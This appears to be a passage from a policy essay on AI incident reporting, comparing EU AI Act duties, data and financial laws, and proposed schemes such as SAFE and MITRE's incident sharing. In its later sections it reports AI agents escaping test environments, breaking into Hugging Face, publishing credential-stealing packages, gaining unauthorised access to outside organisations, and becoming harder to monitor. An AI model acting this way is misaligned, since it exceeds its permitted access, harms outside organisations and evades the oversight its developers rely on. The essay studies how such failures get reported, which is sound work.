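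The other AI laws would not require a report either. The EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models apply to the developer of the rented model, which may never hear about the payments and would have to report them only if they led to one of the listed harms. California, New York and Illinois also put the duty on frontier developers, and a misdirected payment for varnish falls far short of a critical safety incident.

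### A leak, an injured worker and a hiring tool

Suppose the agent instead emails the payroll file, with the salaries and bank details of 600 employees, to 40 suppliers. The protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, so the leak might count as one of the four kinds of serious harm. Article 73 still would not apply, because the agent is not high-risk. Data protection law would probably require the company to report the leak, but as a data breach.

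Suppose another program assigns warehouse tasks according to each worker's past speed. It keeps giving the heaviest loads to one fast worker, who injures his back and spends two nights in hospital. The high-risk list covers systems that allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits, and the draft guidance counts a stay in hospital as serious harm. If the program had given each load to whoever was free, the rules probably would not have covered the same injury.

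The company could still dispute the cause. Under the draft guidance, the system's failure must have been necessary for the harm to happen as it did, and harm that results from users' wrong and unexpected behaviour does not count. A manager might say the worker lifted the load badly, and the worker might reply that the program should never have sent him so many loads.

The clearest case is a hiring tool that rejects thousands of women because of their sex. Such a tool is a high-risk system that has caused a large-scale breach of fundamental rights, and the draft guidance gives almost exactly this example. If the furniture maker bought the tool, the software company that sold it would have to report the breach, and the furniture maker would have to inform both the software company and the authority.

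Even the hiring tool may be exempt if it came into use early enough. Under Article 111 in Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, the rules apply to a high-risk system already in use before the postponed starting date (December 2027 for hiring tools) only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same, but a private employer could keep an unchanged tool outside the rules indefinitely. Companies often update their software, so many will lose this exemption, though they may disagree with the authority about which update was significant.

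### "Placed on the Union market"

The answer is less certain if the furniture maker built the hiring tool itself. Article 73(1) requires reports from providers of high-risk systems "placed on the Union market". The Act defines this as supplying a system for the first time, for distribution or use, in the course of a commercial activity. A company that uses its own tool on its own applicants does not supply it to anyone. The Act has a separate term, "putting into service", which includes a company's first use of a system it built for itself, but Article 73(1) does not use that term.

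Read literally, Article 73 does not cover tools that companies build and use only internally, because it applies to systems "placed on the Union market". The definitions of a provider and of post-market monitoring mention both placing a system on the market and putting it into service, which suggests that legislators knew the difference. The European Commission's *Article 73* page shows that the phrase "placed on the Union market" is still there after the 2026 amendment.

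There are good arguments against the literal reading, one of them in the same article. Article 73(9) limits reporting for some systems "placed on the market or put into service" by providers that already have equivalent duties under other laws. Legislators would hardly have needed to limit reporting for in-house systems if their providers had nothing to report. The law's purpose also supports covering these systems, since a biased hiring tool harms a rejected applicant just as much when the employer wrote the software.

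The new Article 75 makes the gap look even more like a drafting accident. It requires companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model to report "any serious incidents" to the AI Office, and does not mention the market. Under this wording, and for no obvious reason, an AI developer that used its own model to screen its job applicants would have to report a serious failure, while a furniture maker that built a similar tool on a rented model might not.

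The Commission's draft guidance does not settle whether Article 73(1) covers in-house systems. It restates the article without the words "placed on the Union market", which might suggest that they are covered, but it never discusses a company's own use. It also tells providers who don't know where an incident happened to use the deployer's business address, which assumes that the provider and deployer are separate organisations. A company facing a fine could rely on the Act's wording, which guidance cannot change.

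Article 26(5) probably closes much of the gap. It requires deployers of high-risk systems to tell the provider and the authority immediately about any serious incident they identify, and it does not explicitly limit this duty to systems that have been on the market. The furniture maker is its own provider, so in practice it would only have to inform the authority. Under the draft guidance, "immediately" in this article means within 24 hours, so the authority might hear about the hiring tool two weeks before the Article 73 deadline.

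The authority would lose the benefit of Article 73's other requirements. After a report under that article, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault, and it must not alter the system in a way that could spoil a later inquiry without first telling the authority. A deployer must keep the system's logs for at least six months and cooperate with officials. But Article 26(5) doesn't require it to explain what went wrong, so a company that had built a biased tool could switch it off, send a brief notice and explain nothing more until officials asked.

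### When AI developers use their own models

AI developers are often the first users of their most capable models. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between these models and the public versions to grow, and point out that developers may run them with fewer safeguards, especially in tests. California's SB 53 therefore requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

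According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, a page from the Institute for Law & AI that also contains proposals for California, the rule requires a developer to summarise only the assessments it chooses to carry out, so it can limit what the state learns by assessing less. The law also doesn't authorise officials to share these summaries, although they can share incident reports.

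In California, a critical safety incident report must state whether the event involved internal use, but the thresholds for reporting are the same as for a public product. An AI developer would not have to file a report if its own finance agent sent 300 wrong payments.

SB 53's reporting duty also depends on whether the computing power used to train a particular model exceeded a threshold. LawAI notes that public information does not show whether the unreleased model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in exceeded it. LawAI recommends that frontier developers report qualifying incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, including those still in training. California's governor has ordered officials to recommend changes to the law, including a definition that would cover incidents like the break-in.

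### What the company writes down

The furniture maker will probably keep some record of the wrong payments. The timber merchant's call becomes a ticket in the system staff use to track problems. The accounts clerk files it under the closest available category, "wrong bank details". An engineer discovers that the agent matched invoices to the wrong rows, fixes the fault and closes the ticket. Because so much money was involved, the team may also write a post-mortem, a short account of what happened, why, and what to change. Many software teams avoid blaming individuals in these documents, for much the same reason that ASRS protects pilots.

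The post-mortem may be excellent, and useful to any company whose agent reads a supplier list, but it stays on the furniture maker's own computers. If the managers later search the tickets for "AI" to count their AI failures, they may miss even this one.

Staff also can't write a ticket about a failure that nobody notices. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study by Yan and colleagues (2025) of incidents in generative AI cloud services, which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Large cloud services usually have engineers and automated alarms to detect failures at any hour. A furniture maker that uses an AI agent for finance may depend even more on people to report problems.

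The figure also leaves out failures that both the people and the monitors missed. Out of 100 known incidents, the monitors would have caught about 62. If another 50 went unnoticed, the monitors' real share would be 62 out of 150, or 41%. More alarms would not fully solve the problem. Staff have to check each one, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that large numbers of alerts create a heavy workload. They also warn that some signs of a failure are spread across several companies. For example, each of the 300 recipients can see only one wrong payment.

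If one of them refuses to return the money, lawyers may take over the inquiry. Legal privilege allows a company to keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court, and US law also gives some protection to documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. The company can't use privilege to hide that it made 300 payments, but it may be able to withhold its lawyers' analysis of why it made them.

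Companies cannot always keep their analyses of failures confidential in court. In 2020, a US federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a very similar report even without a lawsuit. Rulings like this give lawyers a reason to restrict who sees an analysis, or to ask for less of it in writing. Those precautions may be sensible in a lawsuit, but they make it harder to pass on the lessons, even to the company's own engineers.

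Confidentiality clauses, which are common in business software contracts, can also keep a failure private. Such a clause might stop the furniture maker from repeating what the model's developer told it about the fault, and stop the developer from identifying the furniture maker. If five customers complain about the same fault, the developer can see the pattern, but each customer may think it is the only one affected. A contract generally can't cancel a legal duty to report, but nobody has such a duty for the finance agent. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires providers and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs. It requires nothing similar for an agent that pays invoices.

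### Data, finance and securities rules

Several older or more general laws require companies to report failures whether or not AI was involved. They cover some cases that the AI laws do not.

| Rule | What a company must report | First deadline | Would the 300 payments count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | A security breach that exposes, changes or loses personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware | Probably not, but the payroll email probably would |
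| EU cybersecurity law (NIS2) | A significant incident at an organisation in a listed sector, such as energy or health | 24 hours after becoming aware | No, because furniture making is not a listed sector |
| EU financial resilience law (DORA) | A major computer-related incident at a bank or other financial company | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware | No, but a similar failure at a bank might |
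| US securities rules | A cybersecurity incident that would matter to investors in a listed company | 4 business days after deciding that it matters | No, even if the company were listed, because it recovered the money |
| US workplace safety rules | A worker's admission to hospital after an accident at work | 24 hours after learning of it | No, but the back injury would count in California or elsewhere in the US |

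These reports can leave out the AI entirely. Under data protection law, the furniture maker would have to describe the payroll breach, the approximate number of people and records affected, the likely consequences and its response, but it would not have to identify the model or its version. An official might read that an email went to the wrong recipients without learning whether an AI or an employee sent it. The workplace safety report could likewise record a back injury without mentioning the program that assigned the loads.

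US securities filings are unusual because they are public and name the company. But the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023 rules don't require companies to disclose technical details that would hinder their response to an incident. The rules also concern unauthorised events on a company's computers. If an agent pays the wrong supplier while using the access its owner gave it, the mistake may not count as such an event, even if the company loses enough money to worry investors.

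Under the EU's draft guidance, more AI failures would be recorded only in reports that don't require information about AI. Where cybersecurity or financial resilience laws already require a report, the draft limits Article 73 to breaches of fundamental rights. If a power company's AI system caused a blackout across a city, the company would report it as a disruption under those other laws. It would also have to file an Article 73 report only if the system cut off poor neighbourhoods first, in breach of the right to equal treatment.

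This saves companies from reporting the same blackout twice, which is a reasonable aim. But the AI Act gives way only to duties "equivalent" to its own, and a report that need not mention the AI is equivalent only in a loose sense. Adding one question about AI systems and their versions to the existing forms would fix much of this problem and burden companies far less than a second report. The Commission has promised to explain how some of these duties fit together, including those under data protection law.

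### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-known internal failures of 2026 became public because they affected someone outside the company where they occurred. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken into its systems. Its security team had detected and stopped the attack, and believed an autonomous AI agent had carried it out. According to *The Courtesy Regime*, a commentary on the disclosures, Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible.

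OpenAI disclosed five days later that its agents had left a closed test environment during an internal evaluation and attacked Hugging Face without being told to. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public on 9 July, and on an unreleased model. OpenAI also reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office.

*The Courtesy Regime* argues that outsiders know about such failures only because somebody volunteers the information. That is slightly too strong in this case, because Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. But its record would have lacked the provider's name if OpenAI had kept quiet. And if the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own computers, Hugging Face would have had nothing to detect.

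Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch, in an article on the LawAI page, begin with the four kinds of serious harm in the EU AI Act. Nobody was injured, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and the public facts show no sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. The fourth kind, serious harm to property, seems to cover only physical objects, at least for AI systems. On this reading, the Act did not require a report.

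The Commission reads the duty more broadly for general-purpose models. Its guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model", and the code of practice that OpenAI signed covers breaches that a model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that this arguably includes attacks by a model on others, as well as theft of the model. They find this reading persuasive because the law exists so that officials learn of dangers only the companies can see. But neither document binds a court, and a company that has not signed the code could insist on the narrower definition.

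The other dispute is about models that nobody outside the company can use. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a news service that covers regulation, reported that it was unclear how this exemption applied to a model that escapes from a test and affects real systems. OpenAI could argue that it never meant to test anything in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face could reply that the conditions were real because its computers were affected.

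The case for a duty to report is stronger because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved. Sol had been publicly released by the time the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems, although the wider incident had begun earlier. Bastians and Herbosch argue that Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act, and that OpenAI then had to report relevant information about the unreleased model too. Their argument would be much weaker if an unreleased model had acted alone. The next such failure could easily involve only unreleased models, and the developer might then decide it had nothing to report.

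In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU AI Office's first use of its new powers. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that article, the office had judged the voluntary disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient. The office asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitored the use of their models. The requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

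Uuk notes that by November the Commission was also asking about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor. If those reports are right, companies may miss more of their own failures, and a duty to report known failures would not cover the ones they miss.

### Which failures did OpenAI report?

OpenAI's other incidents suggest that whether an incident gets reported does not depend only on how much harm it caused. In May 2026, thousands of its agents allegedly ignored instructions and took over a German website. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubted that the takeover met the Act's definition of a serious incident, because the site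 was a dormant wiki and nobody had found any serious harm.

That same month, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI sent no formal report about this. The AI Office knew about the incident anyway and was in contact with the company.

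| Incident in 2026 | Did OpenAI report it to the AI Office? |
|---|---|
| Takeover of a German wiki, May | Yes |
| Flooding of RubyGems, May | No formal report |
| Breach of an Australian government health portal, June | OpenAI has not said |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July | Yes |

All four cases affected outsiders, so the table can't show how many failures stayed inside OpenAI. It does show that the legal uncertainty affects reporting in practice. A company that wants to seem open can report an event that may fall below the threshold, as Hennis suggests OpenAI did with the wiki, but stay silent about another event because the threshold is unclear.

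Public attention may also have prompted other organisations to disclose failures. According to a LawAI event notice, Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute, like OpenAI, announced serious failures to contain AI agents in the weeks up to 24 August. They may have looked harder for failures after the Hugging Face news, or decided that disclosure would be less embarrassing once a competitor had gone first. It seems unlikely that all four organisations had their first such failure that summer.

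### The case against wider duties

Many people would object to making the furniture maker report its 300 payments, and with good reason. The failure took up a week of staff time and caused the company some embarrassment, but it harmed nobody else. The company already has a strong reason to fix the agent, because next time it may not get the money back. Reporting laws are easier to justify when a company's failures can harm patients, drivers or job applicants instead of the company itself.

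Wider duties could also produce more reports than authorities could handle. If 100,000 companies each had one such failure a month, an authority would receive 1.2 million reports a year. Spending 15 minutes on each would take 300,000 hours, or the work of about 180 full-time staff, and most of the reports would concern minor errors such as misdirected invoices. The draft guidance gives a similar reason for its narrow reading of fundamental rights, which is that authorities would otherwise receive information that requires no action.

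Companies also have secrets to protect. A full account of the wrong payments would describe how the agent checks bank details and how large a payment it can make without approval, which would help a fraudster. It might also reveal what the furniture maker pays for timber. An authority can keep reports confidential, but a collection of 1.2 million of them would be an attractive target for thieves.

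A badly designed reporting duty might even make companies look less carefully for failures, because a company that has to report only the failures it knows about can save itself trouble by not checking. Arnold and Llerena make a similar point about risk assessments, which companies may skip or weaken if the results trigger a report and the law sets no minimum standard. LawAI would address this by requiring frontier developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. This makes more sense for a few large AI developers than for every company with a finance agent.

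Supporters of wider reporting duties reply that the failure may have cost the furniture maker little but could still teach others a lot. Another company may use the same model to pay hospitals or pensioners, who can't wait a week for their money. The furniture maker has no reason to think about them when it closes the ticket. The brief, periodic reports that Arnold and Llerena propose would make reporting less work, though they are writing about frontier developers, whose failures can be far more dangerous than a misdirected invoice.

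A threshold would remove much of the burden. If companies had to report only failures that injured someone or cost an outsider money they couldn't recover, perhaps one in a hundred would qualify. The authority would then receive 12,000 reports a year, which two officials could read. LawAI prefers triggers like these, which companies can observe, to asking companies to judge whether an event increased the risk of a catastrophe.

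But the 300 payments would also fall below that threshold, because staff recovered the money. Any threshold high enough to spare the authority trivial reports will probably exclude most near misses at ordinary companies, including some that would have warned others in time. Those companies would need a reason to share such failures voluntarily.

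## Can one reporting system both protect and name deployers?

American aviation uses separate bodies for confidential and named reporting. ASRS removes the airline's name from a pilot's account of a near miss, while the NTSB names the airline when it investigates a crash. A scheme for AI could likewise keep a company's name confidential if it catches a failure in time and publish the name if the failure hurts somebody. One difficulty is that the company is often the first to decide whether anybody was hurt.

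### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim break the design of a reporting system down into seven choices.

| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Aim | Learning or accountability |
| Who sends and receives reports | Users, victims, employees, companies, outside experts, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| How far the danger has gone | A flaw, a flaw in a setting where it could do harm, a near miss, or harm |
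| Enforcement | Voluntary or required by law |
| Who knows the reporter's identity | Everyone, only the recipient, or nobody else |
| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, an audit or regulatory action |

Some of these options tended to go together in the nine American industries that Wei and Heim studied, which include nuclear power, pesticides, dams and workplace safety, though in theory a designer could combine them freely. Laws that require companies to report usually cover deaths, injuries and other serious harm, and a regulator usually receives the reports. Near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary, and agencies with no power to punish tend to run the systems meant for learning. The division isn't strict, since many systems accept near misses and harmful events through the same channel.

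Wei and Heim suggest that anyone who wants both learning and accountability may need several systems, each with one aim. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. Some overlap between systems is useful. In a study they cite, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the FAA's reports of aircraft hitting wildlife, and added information to another 7% that other sources had also reported.

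Too many overlapping reporting requirements burden the organisations that have to report. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center avoids this problem for chemical spills and railway accidents by taking a single report and forwarding it to the right agencies. A hospital could report an AI failure to a similar centre, which could send the hospital's name to a regulator but not to a public database.

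Legal duties can also change what companies do. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari, who found that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% when companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves also took the encryption key. States that closed this loophole received 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. A rule that named companies only for serious harm would give them a similar reason to look for exemptions.

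The nine industries are better evidence of which designs people have found workable than of which design prevents the most harm. Wei and Heim chose the systems deliberately, looked only at the United States and did not fully compare their costs and benefits.

### Reports from companies, volunteers and the public

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a hybrid of three kinds of reporting. Organisations would have to report certain incidents. Individuals and groups could voluntarily report other incidents, usually to a government agency or a professional body. The public, journalists and watchdogs would have their own easily accessible channel.

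If the scheduling assistant delayed a scan and the patient's tumour grew, a law of this kind might require the hospital to report the incident. The clerk could voluntarily report a booking she had restored in time, and the patient could describe the appointment she missed. The hospital would then have less to gain from staying silent, because the clerk or the patient might speak up.

CSET argues that no single kind of reporting is enough. It found that voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. Public reporting also has gaps, because people often complain to whoever sold them the product. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, and 10% told a government agency. Most patients would probably complain to the hospital, so a public channel might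 receive few reports unless hospitals had to pass complaints on.

CSET wants a single government body to set minimum requirements that other agencies and non-profits could adapt, so that reports are comparable. An independent agency would investigate significant incidents, much as the NTSB investigates crashes. Combining the three channels does not by itself settle when the public would learn a deployer's name.

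### A confidential hub in the US government

Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, proposed a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub. It would probably belong to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards but does not regulate companies. Reporters could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. The public would see some of the data, often in less detail than officials would. They estimated that the hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year.

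The hub would reward companies that let it share redacted, unnamed versions of their reports by showing them more of other contributors' data, or showing it to them sooner. This might appeal more to a bank with a security team than to a clinic that has nobody to read the data.

Hub staff could also pass incidents to the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, both of which can take companies to court. The proposal recommends steps to minimise retribution against organisations that report voluntarily, but a cautious lawyer would want a firmer promise. Robusto argues in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* that Congress should pass a law creating the hub, partly so that the hub can offer strict guarantees of confidentiality.

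The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, would make some reports compulsory. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), its US director, Caroline Jeanmarie, suggested requiring companies to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Companies could choose whether to report near misses and lesser failures.

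Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, replied that sweeping requirements would burden companies and might produce little useful information. He also warned that reports could lead to lawsuits. Jeanmarie answered that taking part would reduce that risk, because a company that had learned from other firms' incidents and improved its product could show a court that it had acted reasonably.

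Her argument holds for a company that acted on the warnings, but a company that read them and did nothing would have created evidence against itself. Fear of lawsuits also seems to discourage reporting. In a survey of health workers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

Congress does not appear to have created the hub. According to Robusto, a House committee approved a bill in September 2024 that would have required only a study of how to set up an incident database. In May 2026, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon) was still outlining the problem for a NIST workshop.

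### The draft Shared AI Findings Exchange

Technology companies have proposed their own scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). On 4 August, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited comments on a draft. Its contributors included Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat, all members of the Open Secure AI Alliance. The alliance had more than 120 members, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

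Hugging Face was helping to write rules for the kind of break-in that OpenAI's agents had carried out against it the month before. Cybersecurity Dive pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a member of the alliance.

The draft invites deployers to take part, along with AI developers, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Members would agree to report an incident if an AI system

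- accessed or exploited another organisation's system without authorisation;
- breached confidential information; or
- kept probing a live system after its operator suspected that this was unauthorised.

They would also report certain near misses. A company that thought its agent was attacking a simulation would still have to report a real break-in, because intent makes no difference under the draft.

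This list covers security failures, so it would leave out many failures that ordinary deployers have. The forty lost bookings and the furniture maker's 300 wrong payments would probably not count, since both tools used only the access their owners had given them. The payroll email would probably count, because it revealed confidential information.

Suppose the software company behind the scheduling assistant joins SAFE. On Monday 1 March 2027, it discovers that the assistant has shown one hospital's appointment list to another. If every deadline runs from that discovery, the company has the following timetable.

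| Time limit | Date | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | 1 March, ideally | Tell the affected organisations |
| 72 hours | 4 March | Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | 5 March | Send SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | 31 March | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| 90 days | 30 May | Give an update on the repair |

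The 30-day report would make SAFE more open than its confidential reports suggest, because a company that publishes an account of its own failure would presumably have to identify itself. The software company could do so without naming either hospital, which would protect the deployers. But if a member hospital had to publish the report, it would be naming itself.

The draft makes publication "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", according to Cybersecurity Dive. After a serious incident, a company's lawyers could nearly always find a legal reason to delay publication.

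Members would also have to preserve evidence, including prompts, records of the agent's steps, and the permissions and credentials it used, so that investigators could still find the logs months later. The rule would also counter a problem Wei and Heim describe, in which companies deliberately keep fewer records because they expect to be sued.

Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that SAFE was modelled on ASRS. He compared the software that runs an agent, and can monitor everything the agent does, to an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison fits crash investigations better than ASRS, whose staff rely on what pilots tell them. ASRS also doesn't protect pilots who report accidents, whereas SAFE would collect reports of completed break-ins. SAFE members would therefore keep detailed evidence of some of their worst failures, and according to Axios, the scheme offers companies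 no formal legal protection for disclosing them.

SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend ways to prevent them. The Linux Foundation suggests SAFE could also publish tests, rules for detecting attacks and safer settings. A test for whether an assistant mixes up two hospitals' lists would help other software companies even if they never learned which company had failed it.

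In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's page *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments. The alliance does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026, so all these deadlines remain proposals.

### Sharing within a trusted group

MITRE, an American non-profit that also runs a widely used public list of software vulnerabilities, already has a confidential scheme called AI Incident Sharing. It launched the scheme in September 2024 for a community of trusted contributors (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, 2024). The project's partners included many organisations better known for using AI than for developing it, such as JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and the hospital company HCA Healthcare.

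Anyone can report an incident to MITRE, which then considers the submitter's organisation for membership of the group that receives anonymised data about other incidents. This reward resembles the one proposed for the federal hub. SAFE would give its members deadlines and expect them to publish, but MITRE relies on organisations wanting to see the data.

A case study that MITRE published around the launch explains a series of attacks without naming any deployer. The attackers used a missing authorisation check in Ray, a program for running AI workloads across many computers. For seven months, they stole information and mined cryptocurrency on other people's machines, at an estimated cost of almost $1 billion. Security scans had missed the flaw because people disagreed about whether it was a flaw or a feature. Other Ray users could act on this account without knowing which companies the attackers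 had hit.

The case study was public, but the anonymised incident data goes to the trusted group. A small clinic outside the group might not hear about a failure that members already know how to prevent.

The largest AI developers have an even smaller group. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Members may use what they learn only for safety and security. The forum reports that the exchange has led to concrete improvements, but gives no examples.

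The Frontier Model Forum accepts that governments may require companies to report precisely defined incidents, but would keep the sharing of near misses voluntary. It also argues that sharing information in confidence should not trigger a legal duty to report, because such a duty would make companies share less. That is probably true, but without the duty, six competitors could know about a danger that no authority has heard of.

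### Who would control SAFE?

In a CircleID article, Gabriel Accascina objects that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, a public body with no commercial interest in the reports. Under SAFE, governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers". He wants bodies such as the OECD and the UN to help define incidents and spread the lessons, without a veto or access to confidential reports. He warns that legitimacy is hard to add later, citing the internet's system of names and addresses, where adding it took from 1998 to 2016.

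The Linux Foundation's announcement promises independent governance that represents the whole field, so that no single company or part of the industry controls SAFE's findings. This would stop a company such as Nvidia from dominating the exchange, but it would help less if most members shared an interest in keeping failures quiet. This governance is also still only planned. The newsletter TinyFish (2026) noted in August that reports would go to the alliance itself.

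Accascina also worries that members could block publication by calling it unsafe. He would keep reports confidential but make their lessons public by default. Any exception would be narrow and temporary, and someone other than the company could review it. The company could still correct errors and point out specific dangers. The drafters do not appear to have replied directly. Their promise of neutrality covers SAFE's own findings, but each company might still decide when to publish its 30-day report.

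Justin Philip Flores's objection that SAFE can't compel anyone to provide evidence is the hardest to answer. He cites ROME, an AI agent that escaped during training at Alibaba. A firewall caught it, and the team at first suspected an ordinary security incident. They traced the activity to their own agent only after comparing the firewall's timestamps with the training records, and later described it briefly in a much longer paper. If SAFE's deadlines run from discovery, a member in that position might not have to report until it had worked out what happened.

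Axios reports that the alliance expects companies to take part because security teams already share information about threats. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, said there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. That is encouraging, but he was talking about a draft that had not yet required anyone to report a failure. Security teams are also used to warning each other about outside attackers, but a SAFE report might have to explain why a company's own agent attacked someone else. Few companies joined the American railway scheme that was also modelled on ASRS.

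Customers could supply some of the missing pressure. A hospital group could buy only from SAFE members and write the deadlines into its contracts. A supplier that hid a failure would then risk losing the contract as well as its reputation.

### Four ways to combine secrecy and names

The earlier calculation for a company that cares only about money can also show what a deployer would gain by staying silent. If the deployer is a hospital and the figures are the same, it would lose $1 million if a hidden failure were exposed. A confidential report would cost it $50,000, and immediate publicity would add $450,000.

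The example also assumes that if the authority waits a year before naming the hospital, the publicity costs only $150,000, because the hospital has fixed the fault by then. If the authority publishes a code instead of a name, the example assumes a 10% chance that a reader identifies the hospital, which adds an average of $45,000. All these figures are invented, and they leave out fines.

| Rule | Cost of reporting | Chance of exposure above which the hospital reports |
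|---|---:|---:|
| Near misses stay confidential | $50,000 | 5% |
| Serious harm is public at once | $500,000 | 50% |
| The name is public after a year | $200,000 | 20% |
| The name is public after three reports: first report | At least $50,000 | At least 5% |
| The name is public after three reports: third report | $500,000 | 50% |
| The regulator knows the name and researchers see a code | $95,000 | 9.5% |

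One system could keep near misses confidential and name the hospital when the harm is serious. Under this rule, a hospital saves only $50,000 by hiding a near miss but $500,000 by hiding a serious harm. However, patients and relatives often notice serious harm, so hospitals face the threat of publicity mainly for the failures that are hardest to hide.

The system has trouble with failures whose harm is not yet known. If a scan is six weeks late, the hospital can save $450,000 by calling it a near miss before anyone knows whether the patient's tumour has grown. If the authority later publishes the hospital's name, other hospitals will be afraid to report near misses, but if it never does, hospitals will file early to keep their names secret. The authority could follow the FAA and keep the report confidential but act on evidence from elsewhere, such as the patient's complaint.

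A system that did both would also need to define serious harm clearly. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and still had no settled definition four years later.

If hospitals are named after a delay, one that reports a fault has a year to repair it before the public finds out. If it stays silent, it saves $200,000 and may never be named in the record if the logs disappear before anyone asks for them. A fixed date would also stop the hospital from postponing publication indefinitely, which is Accascina's concern about SAFE.

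During the delay, patients go on using the hospital without knowing about the problem, and a patient who was harmed may need the hospital's name to claim compensation. The authority could require the hospital to tell affected patients immediately and publish early if the fault continued.

If a system names deployers only after repeated failures, a hospital's first report costs it little more than a confidential one would, but its third costs $500,000. A hospital with two reports on file therefore has a strong reason to hide its next failure, and many hospitals in the record may stop at two reports.

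With a low limit, the authority would also name organisations that were merely unlucky. If 20 equally careful firms each file an average of two reports a year, the Poisson formula used earlier gives each a 32% chance of filing three or more in a given year. With a limit of three, the authority would name six or seven of them in a typical year. With a limit of six, each firm's chance falls to 1.7%, but there is still a 28% chance that at least one of the 20 reaches it.

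The authority could avoid both problems by counting only failures that auditors or other outsiders find. A hospital's own reports would then never bring it closer to being named, so it would have less reason to hide the third failure.

If the regulator sees full identities and researchers see only codes, the hospital saves $95,000 by staying silent and avoids the regulator's attention. If the regulator can also fine the hospital for what it reports, a 10% chance of a $1 million fine would raise the expected cost of reporting to $195,000, and the hospital would report only if the chance of exposure were above 19.5%.

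The public would depend on the regulator to act, and Wei and Heim point out that regulators may avoid inviting reports that could make them look bad. Persistent codes would give outsiders some way to check whether the regulator had acted. Researchers who saw nine similar reports from "Hospital 17" could ask the regulator what it had done about them without knowing which hospital it was. An injured patient would still need the hospital to tell her what had happened.

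A penalty for silence would strengthen all four rules. If an exposed hospital had to pay a $1 million fine for hiding the failure, it would lose $2 million instead of $1 million, and every percentage in the table would halve. The lowest would then be 2.5%, so a hospital with a 2% chance of exposure would still stay silent in every case. If random audits raised the chance to 15%, it would report near misses, accept being named after a year and give the regulator its name. It would still hide a serious harm if reporting it led to immediate publicity, unless a patient, a relative or an employee was likely to reveal it.
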